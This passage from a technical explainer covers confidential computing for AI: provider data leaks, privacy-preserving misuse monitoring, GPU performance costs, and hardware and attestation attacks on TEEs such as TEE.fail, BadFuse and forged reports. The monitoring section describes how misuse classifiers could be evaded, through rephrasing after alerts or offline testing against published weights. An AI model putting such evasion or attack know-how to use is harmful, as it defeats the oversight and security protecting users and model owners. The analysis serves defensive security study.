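Three days after Dragos published the study, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model providers, responded in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR list, some only as a precaution. (An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model.) The company said the study showed no breach of its own systems. It will require validation before restoring an endpoint to the list, and it is adapting the canary method for continuous testing.

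A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement binds only the company that signs it, but a prompt may pass through several others. OpenRouter's customers can restrict their requests to ZDR endpoints, but the default setting allows providers that may store data. Opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but still allows those that only store them.

### When a private service leaks

TEEs didn't protect every provider from these thefts. According to Miller, the three that OpenRouter dropped were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and Phala runs all its models in TEEs. Its breached server was in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

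In the same month, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEEs of another provider, NEAR AI. The program that served the models had a control route that could run code, and NEAR had never set a password for it. A second bug let the attacker reach the route from outside. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but not the two flaws that made it exploitable. Companies that specialise in TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so two incidents among them in one month is a poor record, though the sample is small.

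The checks that users rely on can also be faulty. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) summarises an audit of six TEE-based AI services that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the server was running a different model from the one the user requested. An approved program could also send a copy of the prompt to the untrusted host.

Kang's team has tried to rule out such copying with mathematical proofs. They proved that one small program for running language models can't create or change files and can send its output only to a designated channel. Another proof covers a service that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Commercial systems are far larger and change constantly, so such proofs probably won't cover a leading chatbot soon.

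### Is a server an "end"?

Companies disagree with some researchers about whether to call these services end-to-end encrypted. Supporters of the term argue that the user's device picks the TEE, checks its software and encrypts the prompt directly to it, so every machine in between handles only ciphertext. They can also point out that messaging apps depend on trusted hardware and software. WhatsApp users have to trust the maker of the recipient's phone, and a malicious update to the app could copy their messages.

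Knodel and colleagues object to treating a TEE as interchangeable with end-to-end encryption, and they are right that there is an important difference. In messaging, the phone at the other end belongs to the person the sender wants to talk to. A TEE usually sits in a building run by the company that the encryption is meant to exclude, or by that company's supplier. The company also writes the software and could use its physical access to attack the machine.

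If one member of a WhatsApp group asks for a summary, the app sends everyone's messages to the TEE, even though the others never chose it as an endpoint. Members can block AI features in a chat, but only if they know about the setting and turn it on. Knodel and colleagues recommend keeping AI features off until users opt in.

Their paper recommends processing messages on the device whenever possible. If messages have to go to a server, no third party should be able to read them, and the service should use them only to answer that user's request. The paper also says a messaging company shouldn't claim end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses people's messages for AI by default.

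The paper is stricter about training, arguing that using encrypted messages to train a shared model is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. A model can memorise a phone number from one person's messages and later reveal it to a stranger. Even if it never repeats a message, its answers depend partly on the messages' contents, which end-to-end encryption is supposed to hide. Training inside a TEE wouldn't solve this, because the information leaks when people use the finished model. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, limits but doesn't eliminate what the model can reveal about any one message. A model trained on one person's messages for that person's own use avoids the problem.

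Cohere's primer uses the phrase "end-to-end encryption to the TEE", which is more accurate than "end-to-end encrypted AI" because it shows customers where the encryption ends.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, who discussed the paper in January 2025, was more concerned about whom an AI agent would ultimately work for. An agent could run on a perfectly private server and still report its user to the company or the police. Companies are now building systems to detect misuse without reading prompts, and these systems raise the same question.

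### Catching misuse without reading prompts

A provider that can't read prompts can't review them for signs of a cyberattack or a weapons project. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the policy changed.

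Checking each prompt and then deleting it would miss some attacks that are spread across several requests. For example, someone might ask how a type of industrial controller works, then how to scan for it, then how to get past its login. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's view that such requests can look like ordinary research until someone examines them together. A monitor therefore has to keep information about earlier requests, which is hard to do while promising to store nothing.

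OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, stores the content in encrypted form and uses automated software to look for patterns across it. OpenAI says that if it provides the storage, the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. When the software detects a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the conversation.

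The software that checks the content still has to read it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a USENIX conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposed using confidential computing and attestation to give strong guarantees about how such systems handle data. A classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and suspicious ones, could run inside a TEE and send out only an alert. Tetali acknowledged that appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult.

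False alarms are likely to be a serious weakness. A service might have 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve dangerous misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who could read the conversations might clear many of the false alerts in seconds. If they see only a category and a severity, they have to choose between punishing thousands of innocent users and ignoring most alerts.

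Sending the details to the customer works well when an employee misuses an honest company's account. But if the customer is the attacker, they learn from the alert which requests to rephrase and have no reason to share the conversation with OpenAI.

The method also conflicts with hiding the sender. If a relay removes the user's address and each request carries an unlinkable token, the classifier can't link related requests, and the provider can't easily ban whoever sent them. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by offering the system only to eligible business and API customers, whose accounts it can identify. As an exception to its promise of zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting.

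Users have reason to worry that a classifier might look for more than cyberattacks. A government could order the provider to flag political speech too. A public log would show that the classifier had changed, but not what the new version detects. If the provider published the classifier's weights, researchers could test it for hidden targets, but attackers could also test prompts on their own computers until they found some that got past it.

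## What does confidential computing cost in speed?

Confidential computing can reduce a model's speed by less than 1% or by more than half. The GPU's calculations barely slow down, because the weights and prompts are already decrypted when it works on them. The delays come from sending commands and data to the GPU and between GPUs, so they depend heavily on the software and on how many GPUs share the model.

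In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured these delays on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload on the same disks and GPUs with the protections on and then off. They also restarted the server between runs, because an early test had shown a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, the company behind C8s, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. They did not test whether the protections keep anyone out, and they left out the time a confidential virtual machine takes to start and attest.

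### The cost of each command

A GPU waits for a command from the CPU before each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and a model may need hundreds of these commands to produce one token. In confidential mode the commands travel over an encrypted channel to a small processor on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

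They checked this figure against a real model with 9 billion parameters answering eight requests at once. Each step produces one token for every request and takes about 185 commands. At 12 microseconds each, those commands should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step took 4.51 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.79 in confidential mode, a difference of 2.28.

That step takes 50% longer, so the server produces 33% fewer tokens per second. Studies of confidential computing use both kinds of percentage, and for the same slowdown the increase in time is always the larger one. The losses below are in throughput (tokens per second) unless the text gives a time.

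Encryption itself accounts for little of this delay, since it used only 0.5% of the CPU's time while the model was generating text. Verma and Drean (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the newer B300 in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Most of the delay they measured came from setup work before the encryption, and they could not find its exact cause. They work for Tinfoil, which runs all its models in TEEs.

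The best remedy is to send fewer commands. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of commands that the GPU can replay when it receives a single instruction. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitates one step of a language model and issues about 181 commands:

| How the CPU sends the commands | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
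| As one CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The first row also shows that 12 microseconds is a minimum. The confidential run took 3.7 milliseconds longer, or about 20 microseconds per command. With all eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, the time to send a command rose to about 31 microseconds.

Real software rarely fits a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, splits the graph at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), so the 9-billion-parameter model still needed 185 commands. Serving more requests at once also reduces the relative slowdown, because the extra 2.28 milliseconds stays about the same while each step does more work.

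### Waiting for data

After each step, the CPU reads the new tokens from the GPU. Normally it copies them in the background while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode the copy goes through a bounce buffer, and the program that schedules the work has to wait for the copy to finish. The GPU sits idle during that wait, even though the tokens take up only a few bytes.

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown with SGLang, another program for serving models. With confidential computing on, the standard version of SGLang lost 34 to 39% of its throughput when it ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. At the busiest setting, the GPU was active 57% of the time instead of 74%, and it drew less power because it was idle more often. A company that lost 39% of its throughput would need about 64% more GPUs to produce the same output.

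A software patch moves the copy to a separate thread so that the scheduler can keep working. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1% of its speed at every load tested, though it lost up to 6.5% with some combinations of prompt and answer length. The comparison somewhat overstates the patches' effect, because a larger model computes for longer in each step and so hides fixed delays better. But the patches also cut the time per token in a single-GPU test from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched ordinary mode, so they probably account for most of the improvement.

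These results show that running a model quickly under confidential computing can require changes to the serving software. NVIDIA advertises that no code changes are needed, which may be true for simply getting a model running. Some common optimisations also increase the overhead. Speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, adds trips between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

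Loading a model is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second from CPU to GPU in confidential mode, against 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, 150 GB of weights would take 43 seconds to load instead of 3. The delay hardly matters for a server that keeps the same model for days, but it is a nuisance for one that often swaps models. The slowdown also depends on the transfer method. Verma and Drean found that in confidential mode, the method engineers normally use for speed became slower than the standard one, which kept 78% of its bandwidth.

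### The cost of traffic between GPUs

Encrypting the data that GPUs exchange also slows down a model that runs on several of them. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs then add their results together in an all-reduce before they start the next layer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this exchange in confidential mode, so a model that exchanges more data loses more time.

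On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing slowed an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, and an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, from 149 to 130. They give both losses as 10%, but these figures imply about 16% and 13%. The mismatch may come from an error, rounding or averaging they don't explain. It doesn't affect their results for whole models, which they measured directly, but an engineer who used 10% to plan a job with heavy traffic might buy too few GPUs.

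Confidential computing slows small messages more. The time for a short write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to encryption, but Verma and Drean found an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, even though Hopper doesn't encrypt the links between its GPUs. Most of the delay therefore probably comes from work the GPU does to set up each exchange in confidential mode, and faster encryption would not remove it.

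Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents the switch that connects the GPUs from adding their results together, as it normally can. The switch has no access to unencrypted data in this mode, so the GPUs have to exchange more messages and do the additions themselves.

A well-configured server can still lose very little speed. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters that uses about 6 billion of them for each token. With patched software, 32 simultaneous requests and answers of 2,048 tokens, confidential computing slowed the model by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so an operator with eight GPUs could run two copies on four each and serve nearly twice as many requests.

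Confidential computing reduces speed more when answers are short. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens, 10% for 512 and 7% for 1,024. The GPUs process all the tokens of a prompt together and must exchange a lot of data before they can continue, but they exchange little for each token they generate. A long answer therefore spreads the delay from processing the prompt over more tokens. A service that sorts emails into categories would lose a larger share of its speed than one that writes reports. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. The 2,048-token setting lost 1.1% in one run and 4.8% in another before repeated tests showed a loss of about 3%.

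### Why the studies disagree

NVIDIA reports that confidential mode keeps up to 98% of ordinary performance. In its own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s, performance fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. These losses are still small and broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's results on patched software.

Two studies of a single H100 disagree more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found a loss of 4 to 8% with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 11.5 to 21% for two models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement arises because the second study divides the difference by the confidential speed instead of the ordinary speed. Its largest gap of 21.1% is a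 loss of about 17% of the ordinary speed.

The table puts the serving results on the same scale:

| Study | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same | 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched software | 34–39% |
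| NVIDIA | B300s | 397-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, unpatched software | 30–57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 10–17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7-billion-parameter model | 4–8% |

Even after the conversion, Wang and colleagues' smaller model lost about 15% at a fixed rate of requests, roughly twice the highest loss that Chrapek and colleagues found. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU, so neither model size nor encrypted traffic between GPUs can explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Chrapek and colleagues generated text in batches of a set size, while Wang and colleagues imitated a live service in which new requests keep arriving. The two teams also used different CPUs and probably different software. Wang and colleagues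 did not record what the GPU was waiting for, so their results can't show what caused the difference.

Their study does show why an average slowdown can mislead a company deciding how many GPUs to buy. The larger model's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in ordinary mode. At 32 requests, a typical user waited 20.8 seconds for the first token in confidential mode, against 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, a difference that a test with light traffic would have missed.

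Chrapek and colleagues also ran models entirely on CPUs. With one processor, the TEE usually reduced throughput by less than 10%. For a small model with few requests, generating a token cost up to twice as much on a confidential GPU as on a confidential CPU, because the GPU's hourly price was much higher. The GPU became cheaper as requests grew longer or more numerous.

### Training on one server

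Early estimates for training were much worse. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that a training step on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Each GPU trained on different examples, then passed its proposed changes to the weights around a ring. This took 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 rounds, and the GPUs encrypted and decrypted the data in every round. Combining many small exchanges into larger ones reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 to a factor of 3. But according to Verma and Drean, the study used emulated drivers, so measurements on real confidential hardware are a better guide.

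Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200 GPUs. In confidential mode, each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. They report a slowdown of 10 to 13%, but this range leaves out a third run, in which a step took 24% longer. That run used FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits to speed up multiplication. The GPUs had to exchange as much data as with the 16-bit format, and FP8 was slightly slower even without confidential mode. Engineers would therefore have had little reason to use FP8 on that server, but 13% is not a safe estimate for a company whose own training depends on FP8.

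Verma and Drean found larger losses:

| Training run | GPUs | Extra time per step | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, mixture of experts, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 11% | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 8 B200s | 24% | 19% |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | 22% | 18% |
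| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 42% | 30% |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 48% | 32% |

LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Each step needs less computation but nearly as many commands and exchanges, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. The two teams also used different training software, which may explain why even Verma and Drean's full fine-tuning lost more speed. Tinfoil also sells confidential computing, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

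A 13% slowdown would lengthen a 90-day training run to about 102 days. A company worried about theft of the finished weights might accept that delay. But these figures come from single servers, and a leading model trains on thousands of GPUs in many servers.

### Training across many servers

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA (2025) listed as unsupported in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked on their server in 2026. Without it, the data have to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU. Each transfer between a CPU and a GPU goes through an encrypted bounce buffer.

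Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. Suppose each GPU must send 20 gigabytes of changes to other servers at the end of a training step. This would take half a second at 40 gigabytes per second and almost 7 seconds at 3. Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-parameter model took about 14 seconds per step on one server, so the slower connection could make each step more than 40% longer. Newer hardware may shorten the transfer. Asad and Grunseid's B200s could exchange about 10 gigabytes per second with the CPU, and at that speed the transfer would take at least 2 seconds. Training software can also reduce the delay by sending data while the GPUs are still computing.

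The data also need separate encryption on the network. Chrapek and colleagues warn that IPsec, a common method, can add up to 90% overhead.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, and nobody appears to have published results from a confidential training run across many machines. The same obstacle affects some large services that read prompts on one group of servers and then have to send the intermediate results, usually over RDMA, to another group that generates the answers.

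NVIDIA plans to replace bounce buffers with a method based on the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Under TDISP, the confidential virtual machine checks the identity and settings of a device, such as a GPU or network card, before letting the device use the machine's protected memory. If the GPU and the network card both support TDISP, the card could also fetch data directly from the GPU without exposing the data to the host.

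TDISP needs support from almost every part of the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that even a PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must be able to pass on encrypted traffic. Intel includes its version, TDX Connect, in Xeon 6 processors, the family used in Asad and Grunseid's server. The processor was therefore probably not the obstacle, but the server still used bounce buffers because it lacked other support.

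TDISP would not remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs in the same server, or restore the ability of Blackwell's switches to add results together. It may not remove all the delay in sending commands, since much of that delay occurs before encryption. It protects data only as far as the network card, so the card would still have to encrypt whatever it sends to other servers.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one protected rack, so a training job can use nine times as many GPUs before it needs the slower network. NVIDIA promises nearly the same speed as without encryption but has not published measurements for the rack.

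## How have trusted execution environments been broken?

Companies accept the slowdown of confidential computing because they expect a TEE to keep the host's administrators out. Researchers have repeatedly got past this protection, either by reading memory inside a TEE or by forging its attestation reports. Some attacks require a few minutes of physical access to the server, while others require only control of its host software. A flaw in how some services use attestation can also send a user's data to the wrong machine, even when the attestation report is genuine.

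### Why memory encryption leaks

A CPU's memory sits in separate modules on the motherboard, so the data travel over wires that a technician can reach. The memory controller encrypts the data with AES and mixes in the physical address, so the same value at two addresses gives different ciphertexts. But the encryption is deterministic, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, both writes give the same ciphertext.

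Suppose a program writes each patient's test result to the same address in turn. An observer on the wires sees ciphertext A for the first patient, B for the second and A again for the third. The observer then knows that the first and third patients had the same result. If they learn from another source that the first patient tested positive, they know the third did too, without the key.

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption on every write. *TEE.fail* explains that Intel gave up that protection on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

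A malicious hypervisor can exploit the same weakness if it can read the ciphertext. AMD's newest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading it, but a probe on the wires still can. This kind of leak can expose AI models as well as passwords and keys. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted a model's weights from patterns in the ciphertext.

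### Attacks on the memory modules

Each memory module contains a chip that reports the module's capacity to the CPU. The BadRAM attack (2024) makes this chip report twice the real capacity, so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then use the second address to reach data that the CPU protects only at the first. AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses when the server starts, and the attestation report shows whether the server has completed it.

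Battering RAM (2025) gets around that check with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the interposer creates the duplicate addresses while the server is running, after the check has finished.

WireTap and TEE.fail, both from autumn 2025, use an interposer to watch the encrypted traffic. WireTap broke SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

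Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. This weakens the common argument that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out a physical attack.

Their most serious result was the theft of the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation reports. To make a signature, the CPU picks a fresh secret number k. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

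s·k = z + r·d (mod n),

where z is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can therefore calculate the private key as d = (s·k − z)/r (mod n).

The signing program works through k a few bits at a time, and at each step it copies a value from a small table. If it takes 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 steps. Equal values have equal ciphertexts, so Chuang and colleagues could tell which entry the program copied at each step and recover k from a single signature. The machine had all of Intel's updates and the highest trust status, "UpToDate".

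On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding was meant to block this type of attack when it came from the hypervisor. The stolen key belonged to OpenSSL and was not AMD's attestation key, so the result on AMD was less far-reaching than the one on Intel.

### How one stolen key harms other customers

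Someone with a stolen Intel attestation key can sign a report with any contents on any computer, even one without a TEE or an Intel processor.

In the earlier example of a hospital that runs an AI company's model on its own servers, a dishonest administrator could buy one Intel server, extract its key and use it to sign a false report. The report would contain the approved measurement, the KMS's latest challenge and the administrator's own public key. The KMS would find a valid signature and an approved measurement, so it would encrypt the data key to that public key. The administrator could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

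The forged report doesn't decrypt data on anyone else's server, so the attacker also has to get users or a KMS to send data to the wrong machine. This is easy for a dishonest operator and harder for an outsider. But every server that runs a model holds the same weights, so one server with a forged report is enough to steal them. WireTap showed this danger on the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain whose servers share a master secret. A server with a forged report joined the network and received the secret.

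Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft. A thief who owns several servers can then extract another.

A forged CPU report also defeats the check on the GPU. NVIDIA's GPU reports don't identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. A remote user therefore relies on the CPU's report to show that the virtual machine checked its own GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They ran a chatbot's web interface and a programming notebook without any TEE, but users who checked would have seen valid attestation from both Intel and NVIDIA.

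### Attacks through the host software

Other attacks need only administrator rights on the host, so a hacker can carry them out from another country. Chipmakers accept that TEEs should stop these attacks, and they usually issue fixes.

AMD's processors did not properly check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a CPU, so a host administrator could load malicious microcode and undermine SEV-SNP. AMD fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, with an update that customers can confirm in the attestation report. In October 2025, AMD disclosed another flaw, which let an administrator tamper with the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. It again released firmware updates. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists three generations of affected processors, Milan, Genoa and Turin, along with their close relatives.

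Some attacks use information that the host legitimately gives the virtual machine. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs. The BadAML attack puts malicious code in these programs. On many systems the launch measurement doesn't cover the tables, so a virtual machine with an approved measurement can still run the host's code. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but the customer also has to know which values to expect.

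### The secret inside AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors also needs no physical access, and AMD's updates do not stop it. Milan, sold as the EPYC 7003 series, was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Each chip derives its attestation keys from a secret seed in its fuses, tiny components that permanently store data.

The derivation should stop an attacker from hiding that a chip is running old, vulnerable firmware. In simplified form, the chip hashes the seed 255 − v times to get the secret for firmware version v. Version 10 therefore gets the seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets it hashed 244 times. Version 11 can compute version 10's secret by hashing its own once more, but version 10 can't reverse a hash to get version 11's. An attacker who takes over version 10 should be able to sign only reports that show version 10, which a careful customer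 will reject.

Shen and Qin defeated this by recovering the seed. They first used a known flaw in the way Milan loads encrypted firmware to run their own code on the chip's security processor, an attack they call MilanLaunchy. The chip blocked that code from reading the fuses but not from writing to them. Their second attack, BadFuse, used this write access to recover the seed. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, even one that AMD had not released.

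The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware in the server's flash memory. The management controller can often replace that firmware remotely, so the flaws in those controllers make the attack more practical.

AMD had disclosed the loading flaw, CVE-2021-26315, in 2021. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The fix for the embedded version of the chip begins with EmbMilanPI 1.0.0.1. The bulletin does not mention BadFuse. AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

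This reply misses the main problem, which is that updated firmware blocks MilanLaunchy only while it is installed. An attacker can put the old firmware back because the chip's permanent startup code still accepts it. AMD's 2021 fix relied on customers seeing the old version number in the report, but someone with the seed can forge that number.

A model owner can protect itself by refusing to release keys to Milan processors. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate BadFuse on those chips. They recommend write protection for the fuses, but this hardware change would not help owners of existing Milan servers.

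### A genuine report on the wrong connection

A service can also misuse a valid attestation report. In attested TLS, the server sends its report while setting up an encrypted connection. Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs, does this by putting the report in the server's certificate. The report covers the client's random challenge and a temporary public key that the TEE has just generated.

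In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina acknowledge on behalf of Cocos AI that this doesn't tie the report to the connection. The report shows that a TEE generated the key, but not that the TEE is at the other end of the connection. An attacker who has stolen the temporary private key can intercept the client's connection and pass the client's challenge to the real TEE. The TEE returns a genuine report, and the attacker uses the stolen key to finish setting up the connection. The client checks the report, finds nothing wrong and sends its data to the attacker.

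Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* traces the problem to timing. The TEE makes its report before the two sides have the key that will encrypt their data, so the report can't cover that key. If the TEE instead makes its report after the connection is set up, it can include a value derived from the connection's own secret. The attacker's connection to the client has a different secret from its connection to the TEE, so a relayed report would fail the check.

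NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. The version field in MITRE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) omits 0.8.2, but the record's description includes it, and the researchers who found the flaw also list it as vulnerable. There was no patch when the entry came out in March 2026. The entry recommended up-to-date firmware, stricter attestation rules and certificates for both sides, but none of these removes the flaw.

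The finders' later draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), urges developers to attest after the connection is ready. Privasys, another affected company, made this change in September 2026. The draft says that the remaining systems that attest early, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and "Meta's AI", are still vulnerable, which implies that Cocos AI has changed its design. Miladinovic and colleagues identify the Meta system as WhatsApp's Private Processing and note that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it without finding the relay attack.

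The flaw is less dangerous by itself than its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 suggests, because the attacker must first steal a key from inside the TEE. Cocos AI also generates a new key for each connection, which leaves the attacker little time to steal it. But an attacker can obtain a key without a physical attack, for example if a faulty random number generator makes the key predictable. Sardar and colleagues point out that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while indicating success.

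The draft compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because TEE.fail has no score. Intel and AMD do not treat it as a vulnerability in their products.

### Is it fair to exclude physical attacks?

On the day researchers disclosed TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position. It also told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors, so TEE.fail will probably keep working as long as those processors are in use.

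Asad and colleagues argue that attacks like TEE.fail confirm that the manufacturers were right to leave physical attacks out of the design, since defending against them takes different and much more expensive measures. The manufacturers did state this limit before the attacks appeared. But Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation doesn't show a customer where the machine is, only what software it is running, so the customer can't tell whether anyone has the physical access that the manufacturers exclude.

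The exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud provider's data centre. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to the right server and recover the data without anyone noticing. A provider that stole its customers' data would risk a business worth far more than most of that data.

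A government might still order the provider to help in secret. The essay cites US national security letters, which forbid the recipient from telling the customer. The US government can use these letters to demand only certain records, such as subscriber details, and would need a different legal power to get a customer's prompts. A customer who fears its provider's government therefore can't rely on the provider's guards.

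Small GPU hosts are harder to trust than large cloud providers. A small host may share a building with other companies and have a few employees who can each open any server. It also has less reputation to lose than Google or Microsoft. If an attack takes 15 minutes and costs less than $1,000, one dishonest technician may be able to carry it out. To judge that risk, the customer would need to know about the host's locks, cameras and staff, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't cover.

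The exclusion makes the least sense on a customer's own premises. The hospital has the server for years, can open it at any time, and is the party the AI company wants to keep away from the weights. An interposer can't reach the memory inside an H100 or B200, but this gives little protection because the weights pass through the CPU first, and the hospital can use a forged CPU report to get the data key without touching the GPU. The TEE therefore can't protect the weights from a hospital determined to take them.

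### Proving where a machine is

Several proposals are meant to show the customer who has custody of the server. They could stop an attacker from passing off a server in a garage as one in a guarded data centre, but they don't repair the memory encryption.

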